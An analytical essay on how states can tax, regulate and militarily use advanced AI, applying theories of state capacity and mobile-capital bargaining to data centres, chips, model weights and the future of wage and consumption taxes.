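# The state's role in the development of advanced AI: taxation, war-making and lawmaking

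## What a state is, and the three powers it holds over production

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence on territory that some state taxes, defends and governs by law. States have used the same three powers on other industries for centuries. They take revenue from an industry, use its products in war, and write and enforce the law under which it works. Each power gives a government ways to change what companies do or who gains from it. How much a government can change depends partly on the technology and partly on what the state has already built, such as tax offices, courts and armies.

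Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. "Advanced AI" also includes the systems leading up to AGI. A developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable models, and compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them. People disagree about where AGI begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, calls one current model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning very strong at some tasks and weak at others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee. These tasks are a small sample of the work in the economy, but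 under the definition used here the result is evidence against the view that AGI has already arrived.

In December 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with its Gemini 4 family. Their order depends on the test. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Google's newest model third overall, behind the other two. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. Developers that let anyone download their models are behind these companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Developers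 may also hold stronger unreleased models, so a government that looks only at public products can misjudge both who leads and by how much.

### Force, war and taxes

The most common definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that a state can be defined by its means but not by its aims. He defined it as a body of people who successfully claim the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. A government that claims this monopoly without achieving it does not qualify. Others, such as private guards, may use force as far as the state permits. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only instrument of government. Under this definition, an AI developer richer than most governments is still not a state as long as public courts and police decide who may enter its data centres.

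According to Weber, the monopoly arose as monarchs took the means of administration, war and finance from the lords who had owned them, much as capitalist firms displaced independent craftsmen. The state now owns the offices its officials work in and the rifles its soldiers carry. Ministries and armies that rent AI models from developers are somewhat like the earlier monarchs, because they depend on someone else for that equipment.

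The American sociologist Charles Tilly read the same history more harshly. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge for reducing it. He argued that the agents of states use organised violence for four activities, each of which tended to leave behind a particular kind of organisation.

| Activity | What the state's agents do | What it left behind |
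|---|---|---|
| War-making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals outside the territory | Armies, navies and supply services |
| State-making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals inside the territory | Lasting instruments of surveillance and control |
| Protection | Eliminate or neutralise the enemies of the state's clients | Courts and representative assemblies |
| Extraction | Acquire the means for the other three | Tax and accounting offices |

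Extraction corresponds to the power over revenue, and war-making corresponds to the power over war. Lawmaking draws on both state-making and protection, because a law needs someone who can enforce it and someone who benefits when it is enforced.

Tilly used an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane to explain why merchants would put up with this. A prince spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes, leaving 25, which Lane called tribute. One merchant pays 10 of that tax and gets safe access to world markets, for which foreign competitors pay their own princes 15. The merchant gains a "protection rent" of 5. A business can therefore benefit from a state that overcharges it, provided that its rivals' states charge them even more.

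In Tilly's account, nation states formed without anyone intending to build them. Rulers fought to hold off competitors, and fighting required men, food and money. A ruler could plunder or confiscate these in the short run, but over a longer period he needed regular taxes and credit. To collect taxes, rulers had to disarm or buy off the local lords who stood in the way. The tax offices, police and courts they set up to do this outlasted the wars. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and assemblies, which limited what later rulers could do.

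The size of the tax apparatus a ruler needed depended on the economy being taxed. Land taxes were expensive to collect, while taxes on trade were cheap, especially where goods passed through a few checkpoints. Denmark profited from this because it sat at the entrance to the Baltic. Holland raised high taxes with a small staff because its economy was rich and commercial. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of larger neighbours with a small tax base, and ended up with an immense bureaucracy.

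Britain is the standard example of what historians call a fiscal-military state, one that organises its finances around the upkeep of its armed forces. John Brewer popularised the idea for eighteenth-century Britain in *The Sinews of Power* (1989). Until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal property and to levy taxes only for war. Apart from a small sum left over from the Stuarts, the national debt dates from the war that England entered in 1689. After each major war, revenue and spending stayed above their pre-war levels, which some historians call a ratchet effect. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) reports that taxes rose from 16 to 20 per cent of GDP during the Whig party's long dominance of Parliament, between 1715 and 1759, and that the government introduced an income tax in its 1798 budget to pay for war with France.

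Estimates of British taxation during the Napoleonic Wars differ. Tilly has taxes rising from 15 to 24 per cent of national income, almost three times the French level, while Besley and Persson give 36 per cent of GDP for 1803 to 1812. Both figures go back to work by the historian Peter Mathias, so the exact level is unreliable, though the upward direction is clear enough. Tilly's overall argument is a hypothesis about a few centuries in one part of the world, and he acknowledged that he offered it with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

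### A model of state capacity

Besley and Persson turned the hypothesis into a formal model of state capacity, which is what a state is able to do rather than what it is entitled to do. Fiscal capacity is the ability to collect tax, and legal capacity is the ability to enforce law. Economists had usually taken both for granted. Besley and Persson model them as investments, and each government must work with the capacity its predecessors chose to build.

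There are two periods and two groups of citizens, one of which governs at any time. In each period the government picks a tax rate *t* and a level of property enforcement *p*, and each has a ceiling:

*t* ≤ *τ* and *p* ≤ *π*

Here *τ* is fiscal capacity. A person who hides income from the tax office keeps only a fraction 1 − *τ* of it, because hiding is costly, so a tax rate above *τ* would drive everyone into hiding. Better tax administration makes hiding costlier and so raises the highest rate the state can charge. Legal capacity, *π*, affects output through credit. Lenders can count on seizing only a share *p* of what a borrower pledges, so they lend only that much. With more judges and better property registers, they lend more, money moves to people with better projects, and national output rises.

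In the first period, the government can spend money to raise either ceiling for the second. It must decide without knowing how badly the country will then need public goods, mainly defence, or who will be in power.

Write *α* for the value of one unit of money spent on defence in the second period, and *φ* for the value that a governing group puts on one unit handed to its own members. Since the group favours itself, *φ* is greater than 1. If war threatens and *α* is at least *φ*, whoever governs taxes everybody up to the ceiling and spends the money on defence. If *α* is lower, the governing group taxes the other group up to the ceiling and pockets the proceeds. For the group deciding whether to invest, the expected value of an extra unit of public revenue is then

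*λ* = Pr(*α* ≥ *φ*) · E[*α* | *α* ≥ *φ*] + Pr(*α* < *φ*) · (*γ* − *ω*)(*φ* − *φ′*)

where *γ* is the chance that the group still governs, *ω* is its share of the country's productive wealth, and *φ′*, less than 1, is the weight it gives to the other group's welfare.

The first term covers futures in which everyone wants the same thing from the state. The second reflects uncertainty about who will control taxation. For a group that owns much of the wealth but expects to lose office, *γ* is below *ω* and the second term is negative, because its opponents could use any fiscal capacity it builds to tax it. A higher risk of external war raises *λ* through the first term, by making the shared-interest futures more likely and more valuable. Political stability also raises *λ*, and under some further conditions so do institutions that make rulers give weight to the other side. Where politics is both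 unstable and unrepresentative, and public goods are never worth more to rulers than handouts to their own side, neither group invests in fiscal capacity.

In the model, expecting a war makes investment in tax collection worthwhile, but a war already under way discourages it, because tax offices then compete with troops for money. The ratchet in British taxes may therefore owe as much to the prospect of the next war as to the current one. The model's result does not fit easily with the simplest reading of Tilly.

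Fiscal and legal capacity are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. The gain from a higher tax ceiling is *λ* multiplied by national output, which grows with legal capacity. The gain from better enforcement includes the share of extra output that the treasury can collect, *τ*. Suppose output is 100 and the tax ceiling is 20 per cent. One more percentage point of tax brings in 1, or 1.2 if better courts lift output to 120. The extra 20 of output yields the treasury 4 when the ceiling is 20 per cent and 8 when it is 40 per cent. The result holds only while *λ* is positive, and it can also fail when wealth is unequal. In the model, investment shifts from taxing property to enforcing property rights as the ruling group's share of productive wealth grows. A government close to the owners of a very profitable industry might behave this way.

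The basic model leaves out some things that matter for AI. In the model, taxes do not discourage investment, and property rights protect people only from one another, not from the government, so it cannot be used to settle arguments about nationalisation.

Besley and Persson also calculated, for roughly a hundred countries, the share of years each had spent in external war from 1816 or independence up to 1975. Countries with more war in their past later had more private credit relative to GDP and better scores for protecting property. They also collected more tax, including more income tax, as a share of GDP. Investor protection showed no relation to war. As the model predicts, both kinds of capacity go with war, which is less obvious than a link between war and taxes alone.

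The correlations do not show that war caused any of this, and Besley and Persson do not claim that they do. The link with war weakens when they compare countries only within the same region, which suggests that much of it reflects the difference between Western Europe and places such as Africa. Strong states may also be more likely to fight wars, or to survive long enough to appear in the data. The pattern is much the same when income per head replaces state capacity, so a history of war is correlated with being rich in general. The data could have contradicted the theory and did not, which I would call weak support for it.

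### Wars that built little

Latin America is the best-known challenge to the claim that war makes states. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that the region's governments fought wars without acquiring strong tax systems or bureaucracies. The wars were limited, and governments paid for them with customs revenue and foreign loans, so they had little need to tax their own populations directly and did not build the offices to do it. Where limited mobilisation did strengthen a state, the effect tended to fade once the pressure of war had passed, rather than persisting as a ratchet effect would.

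This counts against the slogan more than the mechanism. Tilly argued that war strengthens the state because rulers must extract the means of war from people who can resist. If rulers don't have to do that, there is no reason to expect war to strengthen the state. Tilly said something similar about states that emerged from decolonisation, many of which got their weapons and military training from abroad. Their armies grew powerful without the long bargaining with taxpayers that had constrained European rulers. Rivalry over AI may therefore add to state capacity, but how governments pay for it and whom they have to bargain with will matter at least as much as how intense the rivalry is.

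### The productive force and its owners

The rulers Tilly describes wanted capital and cared little who had made it. For AI, it helps to distinguish the thing that produces from the rights people hold over it. Karl Marx's *Preface to A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) provides the vocabulary by distinguishing a society's material productive forces from its relations of production. A productive force is anything that raises what a society can produce, such as a machine, a skill or a source of energy. The relations of production are the arrangements under which people use those forces, and Marx wrote that in legal terms they are property relations.

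A trained AI model is a productive force, as are the data centre that runs it and the skill of the engineers who built it. The developer's shares, its contracts and its right to refuse a customer are relations of production. A government can change these relations without changing the productive forces. If it bought every share in the developer, the chips would go on doing the same calculations. The separation is not complete, however, because engineers can resign when ownership changes and take their skill with them.

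Marx also predicted that productive forces would outgrow the property relations around them, which would turn into "fetters", and that an era of social revolution would follow. One can use the distinction without accepting the prediction. In Besley and Persson's model, influence runs in both directions, because richer countries invest more in courts and better courts make countries richer. It is an empirical question whether AI will force a change in who owns it, or whether existing owners and governments will decide how it develops.

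### Three possible outcomes

Accounts of where this leads fall into three groups: absorption, regulation and rivalry. In accounts of absorption, the state takes over decisions about AI development, through nationalisation or through controls that have the same effect. In accounts of regulation, private developers keep making the decisions, within limits the state sets by law. In accounts of rivalry, competition with other states drives what a government does about AI, including things it would not have chosen without rivals.

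Absorption, regulation and rivalry can occur together. Absorption and regulation determine who decides, while rivalry is a reason for acting. Fear of a foreign competitor could push a government to absorb its developers, regulate them or leave them alone. A government could also take control of the models its armed forces use, regulate the ones that companies sell to the public, and cite the same foreign rival to justify both. Such mixtures are more likely because fiscal and legal capacity complement each other. A state with the money to buy a developer will usually have courts capable of regulating one, so its choice between the two will depend on politics more often than on capacity.

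## Why some technologies are easier for a state to control than others

Even a government with good courts and tax offices can control an activity only if there is something for them to act on. The officials who taxed ships at the entrance to the Baltic depended on the trade following a fixed route. AI has several parts, and a state can control some of them far more easily than others.

### Four properties

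A state's control over a technology depends largely on four properties. The first is mobility, or whether the owner can move the technology or its production to another country. The second is whether production has narrow points it cannot avoid, such as a port or a factory with no competitor. The third is measurability, or whether officials can count the technology without relying on the owner's report. The fourth is concentration, or how few firms own the technology, which matters because a government cannot summon five million users the way it can summon five chief executives.

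Oil in the ground cannot leave, and most of it reaches buyers through pipelines and refineries where an inspector can count barrels. But its ownership is sometimes spread among many producers, which makes it harder to control. In August 1931 the governor of Texas sent the National Guard to shut wells in the East Texas field because many small producers were pumping more than the state allowed. Congress later targeted a chokepoint by banning shipments of the excess oil across state lines. Railways are easier to control than oil because the track is fixed, trains pass through known stations, and one company usually owns a line. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railway companies publish their rates, so anyone could check them.

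Governments keep a firm hold on nuclear material even though it is portable. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and one person could carry that. Governments can control plutonium because producing it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, few organisations run those, and instruments can detect and weigh what comes out.

Encryption software lacks the features that make some technologies easier for a state to control. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, which readers could take overseas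 and scan. The government had relaxed most of the export restrictions by 2000.

The table scores these four technologies and five parts of AI. A 2 means the property gives a state strong control, a 1 means partial control, and a 0 means little or none. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Hard to move | Narrow points | Easy to measure | Few owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Railways | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
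| Nuclear material | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Encryption software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centres, once built | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chips | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trained weights that the developer keeps private | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied open models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because one strong property can make up for a weak one. Plutonium, for example, is hard to control because it is portable, but a state can control the plants that make it because they can't be moved.

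### The parts of AI

Data centres, like railways, are relatively easy for a state to control. They need land, permits and a great deal of power, and nobody can hide one the size of Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt Texas site that will mostly serve Anthropic. Officials can also measure how much electricity data centres use, and Virginia's state budget now taxes each kilowatt-hour. The holder of the customer account is liable for the tax on electricity from the grid. An operator that generates its own power must report its use every quarter to the state's environment department, which checks the figure with the utility regulator.

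However, a state can learn little from a data centre's electricity use about what the machines inside are doing. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that new discoveries affected some cryptographic systems. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries privately. A state can measure electricity use itself, but it still relies on the companies that own the newest models to learn what those models can do.

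Chips have the most concentrated supply chain of all. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The few governments with power over these firms have strong control over the supply, which is why export controls target chips. Everyone else has almost none. This control weakens after a sale, because a chip is small enough to smuggle and looks the same whoever is using it.

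Trained weights are the numbers a model has learned, stored in a file. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights are public, has about 1.1 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable disk, although running the model takes at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. When developers keep their weights private, the state's control depends almost entirely on there being few owners, who have commercial reasons to guard the files. The state would lose that control if the weights were stolen or published even once.

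A government can tax the salaries of a developer's staff and decide who gets a visa, but it cannot measure know-how, and a democracy in peacetime can rarely stop an engineer from moving abroad.

An open model is one whose weights anybody can download. Once people have copied it, it is about as hard for a state to control as the encryption program PGP. But encryption spread when personal computers were cheap. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the politics of computing, compares today's AI with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, because AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. The essay treats this as a danger to liberty, since few parties can afford such machines, but the same trend makes the leading systems easier for a government to find.

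### How mobility limits a tax

Besley and Persson assumed that taxes do not discourage investment, which is wrong for an industry that can choose its country. Let the tax rate be *t* and set the size of the untaxed base at 1. Suppose that the tax shrinks the base to

(1 − *t*)^*e*

where 1 − *t* is the share that owners keep and *e* measures how readily they leave. If the share they keep falls by 1 per cent, the base shrinks by about *e* per cent. Revenue is the rate multiplied by what remains:

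*R* = *t*(1 − *t*)^*e*

A higher rate brings in more from the base that stays and loses the tax on the base that goes. Differentiating gives both effects:

d*R*/d*t* = (1 − *t*)^*e* − *e t*(1 − *t*)^(*e* − 1) = (1 − *t*)^(*e* − 1) · [1 − (1 + *e*)*t*]

They cancel when the square bracket is zero, so revenue peaks at

*t* = 1/(1 + *e*)

With *e* = 0.5, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 67 per cent, and the treasury collects an amount equal to 38 per cent of the untaxed base. With *e* = 4, revenue peaks at a rate of 20 per cent, and the treasury collects 8 per cent. A government that mistook the mobile base for the immobile one and taxed it at 67 per cent would collect less than 1 per cent, because nearly all of the base would have left.

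These values of *e* are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for AI. The right value depends on how long owners have to react and on who is taxing. A company can leave a town more easily than a country, and it gains nothing by moving between countries that charge the same rate. A government that also wants the jobs, or wants the industry on its own soil for military reasons, would set its rate well below the peak.

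### Bargaining before and after construction

Owners of mobile assets can win influence over policy as well as low taxes. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government in need of revenue may do better to bargain with the people whose assets it wants to tax, deferring to their policy preferences so that they become more willing to pay. Owners tend to get a better bargain as their assets become more mobile. This is partly because, under the formula, raising the rate on a very mobile base above 20 per cent loses revenue, so a government that needs more has to make staying more attractive, for example by offering policies the owners prefer.

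The model grew out of the history of parliaments in Western Europe. Bates and Lien used mainstream economics to study how particular parts of the private sector come to control public policy, a subject more familiar from Marxist writing. Applied to AI, their argument implies that developers get their best terms, on both regulation and tax, for whatever they can most credibly threaten to move elsewhere.

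Some historians doubt that tax bargains mattered so much. *Kings as Judges* (2021), a study of the origins of parliaments, criticises the "fiscal fixation" of much social science and argues that the courts and other institutions where rulers and subjects bargained shaped the outcome. If that is right, two governments facing equally mobile developers could concede very different things. The objection does not dispute that mobility makes developers harder to control, but it weakens political predictions based on mobility alone.

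In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the first deal favours the company, because the host government wants the investment and the company could go elsewhere. Once the company has built, its assets become hostages and bargaining power shifts to the government.

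In the formula, the same project might have an *e* of 4 before it is built and 0.5 afterwards, so the tax rate that raises the most money would rise from 20 to 67 per cent. Companies can anticipate this and may build less or demand guarantees, and a government that breaks its promises will find it harder to attract later investors. The temptation to raise the tax is therefore strongest for a government that expects no further investment or no longer wants any.

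### Are data centres hostages?

Planned spending by the large technology companies looks large enough for Vernon's point to matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed that much to future spending. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion of it, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

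But these commitments are promises to pay, and companies have not yet spent most of the money on anything a government could seize or tax. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of the money has nothing to do with data centres. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives a better guide to what companies had already spent by July 2026. Even that spending is spread over many jurisdictions, and part of it went on chips, which owners replace every few years and could replace with chips installed elsewhere. A state can more easily keep hold of the building, the substation and the cooling plant than the computers.

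American states have begun to act on the difference. Washington State exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, but a law enacted in April 2026 ends the exemption for replacement servers. Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6231 House Bill Report* (2026) shows that refurbished data centres lose it too, while new ones keep it for now. PBS's *Virginia has a data center boon* puts the gain to the state at $83 million in the first year. Vernon described a similar pattern, in which companies get generous terms before they build and worse ones afterwards. Bloomberg Tax's *Washington Removes Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment Replacement* (2026) adds that servers in movable or prefabricated units do not qualify either, so the exemption is limited to equipment that will stay in place, whatever the legislators' reason.

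Virginia has taxed data centres more lightly than Vernon's account would suggest. Its electricity tax works out at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state can keep at most $600 million a year. Uptime Institute calculates that a 100-megawatt data centre running at 90 per cent of capacity would pay about $8.7 million a year, and judges that the tax is unlikely to outweigh the state's existing incentives. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* puts the cost of the sales-tax exemption at $1.6 billion in the last fiscal year, so the new tax recovers at most three-eighths of it. Virginia already has so many data centres that it could presumably have asked for more.

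Other states have withdrawn tax incentives for future projects, the opposite of the pattern Vernon described. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) reports that Ohio stopped considering new applications for its exemption after May 2026. Illinois and Arizona have also suspended their incentives, and Maine has repealed its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption*.

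Voters have gone further. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against the data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. The measures differed in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright, while some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, passed an outright ban, and its residents also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

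Neither Bates and Lien's theory nor Vernon's quite anticipates voters who don't want data centres built near them. In an exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Bates and Lien argue that an owner gets concessions by threatening to leave, but that threat doesn't work on people who want the owner to go. In Vernon's theory, the government waits for the company to build and then demands more from it, but these voters don't want it to build on any terms.

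A single town's refusal has little effect on the industry, because the developer can try the next town. After Monterey Park in California passed a permanent ban in June, CoStar found some builders changing their investment strategies to get ahead of the opposition. Many refusals together have a larger effect. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. Texas had told its environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits in September, and its governor-elect campaigned on a moratorium. As the alternatives disappear, *e* falls for every place that still accepts data centres, and those places can charge more. Existing data centres also become scarcer and so more valuable, which gives their owners a windfall and the host state a bigger base to tax. Some of the building may go abroad, though, and the national government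 then loses the data centres that its towns refused.

### How long a lead over open models lasts

A state gains less from controlling data centres and private weights if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. Open models trail closed ones by months, though the exact lag depends on the test. Raschka compared the release date of each major open model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

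The lag is somewhat longer for hacking skills, which worry governments more than most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cyber index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. One explanation is that developers tune open models to the tests they can see, in which case the shorter figures understate the gap. All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer.

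A rule that keeps a dangerous capability inside a few closed developers delays the public from copying something similar by roughly two to ten months. The delay is useful if the state uses it for repairs, such as patching software, but the rule fails as a permanent barrier. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that they can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to benign users, and agrees with them.

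A ban on publishing model weights would slow their spread only from the country that imposed it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated such a ban this year and decided against it. The ban could have bound Amazon but not the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

A state can still control the large-scale use of these models. A person can store Kimi where no official will find it, but serving it to a million customers takes a data centre, which officials can trace through its address and electricity use. Data centres are also the surest means of controlling a closed developer, which could move its headquarters or its weights abroad far more quickly than its buildings. Governments of countries with no data centres and no part in making chips have much less control. They can regulate and tax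 what companies sell to their citizens, but they have little influence over how anyone builds the models. No government has much control over a model small enough to run on a private computer.

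## What a state could tax when machines do most of the work

Where a state can collect tax depends on which assets will stay in the country, but what it should tax depends on the tax's purpose. A tax can pay for public spending, move money from the people who gain from AI to those who lose by it, or make a harmful activity expensive enough that companies do less of it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see a case for all three and suggest spending part of the revenue on oversight of the industry. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

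A tax can be meant to raise money or to reduce a harm, and these purposes can conflict. A tax that stops a harm completely raises no money, so a tax for revenue works best on something people will go on doing. Two people may therefore disagree about a tax on AI only because one wants the money and the other wants less of the activity.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood focus on revenue and redistribution. They assume that machines can do essentially all valuable work, including physical work, and they describe two stages. In the first, wage taxes stop working because workers earn a shrinking share of income, but people still own the machines and spend what the machines earn. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it themselves, for instance to build more data centres and power plants. Consumption taxes then stop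 working too, because much of the output never reaches people as wages or purchases. They don't claim that either stage is certain, since people may keep paying for some things because a human made them.

### Wages

The United States gets about three quarters of its federal revenue from taxing work, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36 per cent of federal revenue. The individual income tax brings in about 49 per cent, and only a fifth of that comes from business and investment income.

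To find the most that a government could raise from wages, Korinek and Lockwood start from a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^*a* · *L*^(1 − *a*)

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and *a* is capital's share of income, which leaves workers with 1 − *a*. People work less when a tax at rate *t* takes more of their pay:

*L* = *L*₀(1 − *t*)^*ε*

The elasticity *ε* measures how strongly they react, as *e* did for the owners of mobile assets. The wage bill falls by less than hours do, because scarcer workers earn more per hour. Revenue is therefore proportional to

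*t*(1 − *t*)^(*ε*(1 − *a*))

This is the formula for a mobile tax base again, with *ε*(1 − *a*) in place of *e*, so revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + *ε*(1 − *a*)). Workers' share of output multiplied by that rate gives the ceiling:

*R*/*Y* = (1 − *a*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *a*))

The table sets *ε* at 0.5.

| Labour's share of income | Wage tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
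| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

The figure in the first row looks large only because the tax has also shrunk the economy. At a 75 per cent rate, hours halve and output falls by 37 per cent, so half of the remaining output is about 31 per cent of the original output.

All American taxes together raise about 25 per cent of GDP. Once labour's share drops below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages can raise that much. The threshold doesn't depend much on *ε*, the elasticity of hours worked. It would be 25 per cent if people never changed their hours and 33 per cent if *ε* were 1.

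Labour's share is still well above this. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employee pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) also reports a record low, using a different measure. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) compares the bureau's figure with 63.9 per cent in early 2000.

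The share would have to fall another 21 points, from 49.6 per cent, to reach the threshold. That would take about fifty years at the average pace since 2000, or about six at the pace of the second quarter of 2026, when the bureau's measure fell by 0.9 points. One quarter is a poor basis for a forecast, but the long average isn't much better if AI becomes able to do most work. The decline began long before today's AI, so it can't be used to measure how much AI has contributed.

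If the tax rate stays the same, wage-tax revenue falls as a share of output in proportion to labour's share of income, so governments would feel the loss well before they reached the limit of taxing all wages. To raise 25 per cent of output, a government that taxed only wages would need an average rate of 50 per cent if workers received 50 per cent of all income, and 62.5 per cent if they received 40 per cent.

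These figures are all shares of output, though, and AI may make output much larger. If output tripled while labour's share fell from 50 to 20 per cent, total wages would still rise by a fifth. A government could then still pay for everything it buys today, but it would struggle to keep incomes from becoming more unequal, which is the main reason Korinek and Lockwood want another source of revenue.

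### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage. A constant consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax of *c*/(1 + *c*) on wages combined with a one-off tax, at the same rate, on the wealth people already hold. For example, someone with $100 in savings and $100 in wages could buy goods worth $160 before tax under a 25 per cent consumption tax, and would have the same $160 to spend if her wages and savings were each taxed at 20 per cent instead. As wages disappear, a consumption tax still raises revenue from existing wealth.

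Economists like a consumption tax because it falls partly on wealth people have already saved, and they can't undo that saving to avoid it. The tax also gives nobody a reason to save less from now on, because the rate is the same whether they spend the money this year or in thirty years. In the extreme case where nobody earns wages and people differ only in inherited wealth, ever higher consumption taxes, with the proceeds paid out equally, would bring everyone's consumption close to the same level without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as a theoretical limit, because evasion and administrative costs would stop any real government far short of it. They estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes.

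The equivalence also explains the main objection to the consumption tax, which is that a retired couple who paid income tax throughout their careers would be taxed again when they spent their savings. Korinek and Lockwood concede that an unexpected rise in the tax is a levy on existing wealth. They do not recommend an explicit levy of this kind because people would see it as expropriation, so part of the consumption tax's appeal is that it has a similar effect but is less visible.

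Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a flat consumption tax takes a larger share of it. A government can offset this by making equal payments to everyone or by taxing income minus savings at rates that rise with the amount.

A uniform consumption tax misses some consumption. It raises the price of a dishwasher but not of washing dishes by hand, and someone who runs an open model at home avoids the tax on an AI subscription. Economists currently advise governments to tax most goods at the same rate, because these distortions do far less damage than discouraging work. Korinek and Lockwood expect the case for varying the rates to strengthen when there is little work left to discourage. A government might then tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that people can readily sell for cash.

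A harder problem is that a consumption tax collects nothing until somebody spends. An owner who reinvests everything pays no tax for the time being, however many companies they control with the unspent fortune. Welfare in Korinek and Lockwood's model depends only on what people consume and how much they work, so any harm from that control itself can't be included.

### Profits and economic rent

A tax on profit can fall on two kinds of income. The normal return is what investors need, allowing for risk, to put up the money. Economic rent is anything above that. Suppose investors will finance a data centre for an expected return of 8 per cent, and it earns 20. The extra 12 points are rent, and a tax that took half of them would still leave 14 per cent, so the project would go ahead. If the data centre earned only 8 per cent and the tax took half of that, investors would build something else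 or not build at all.

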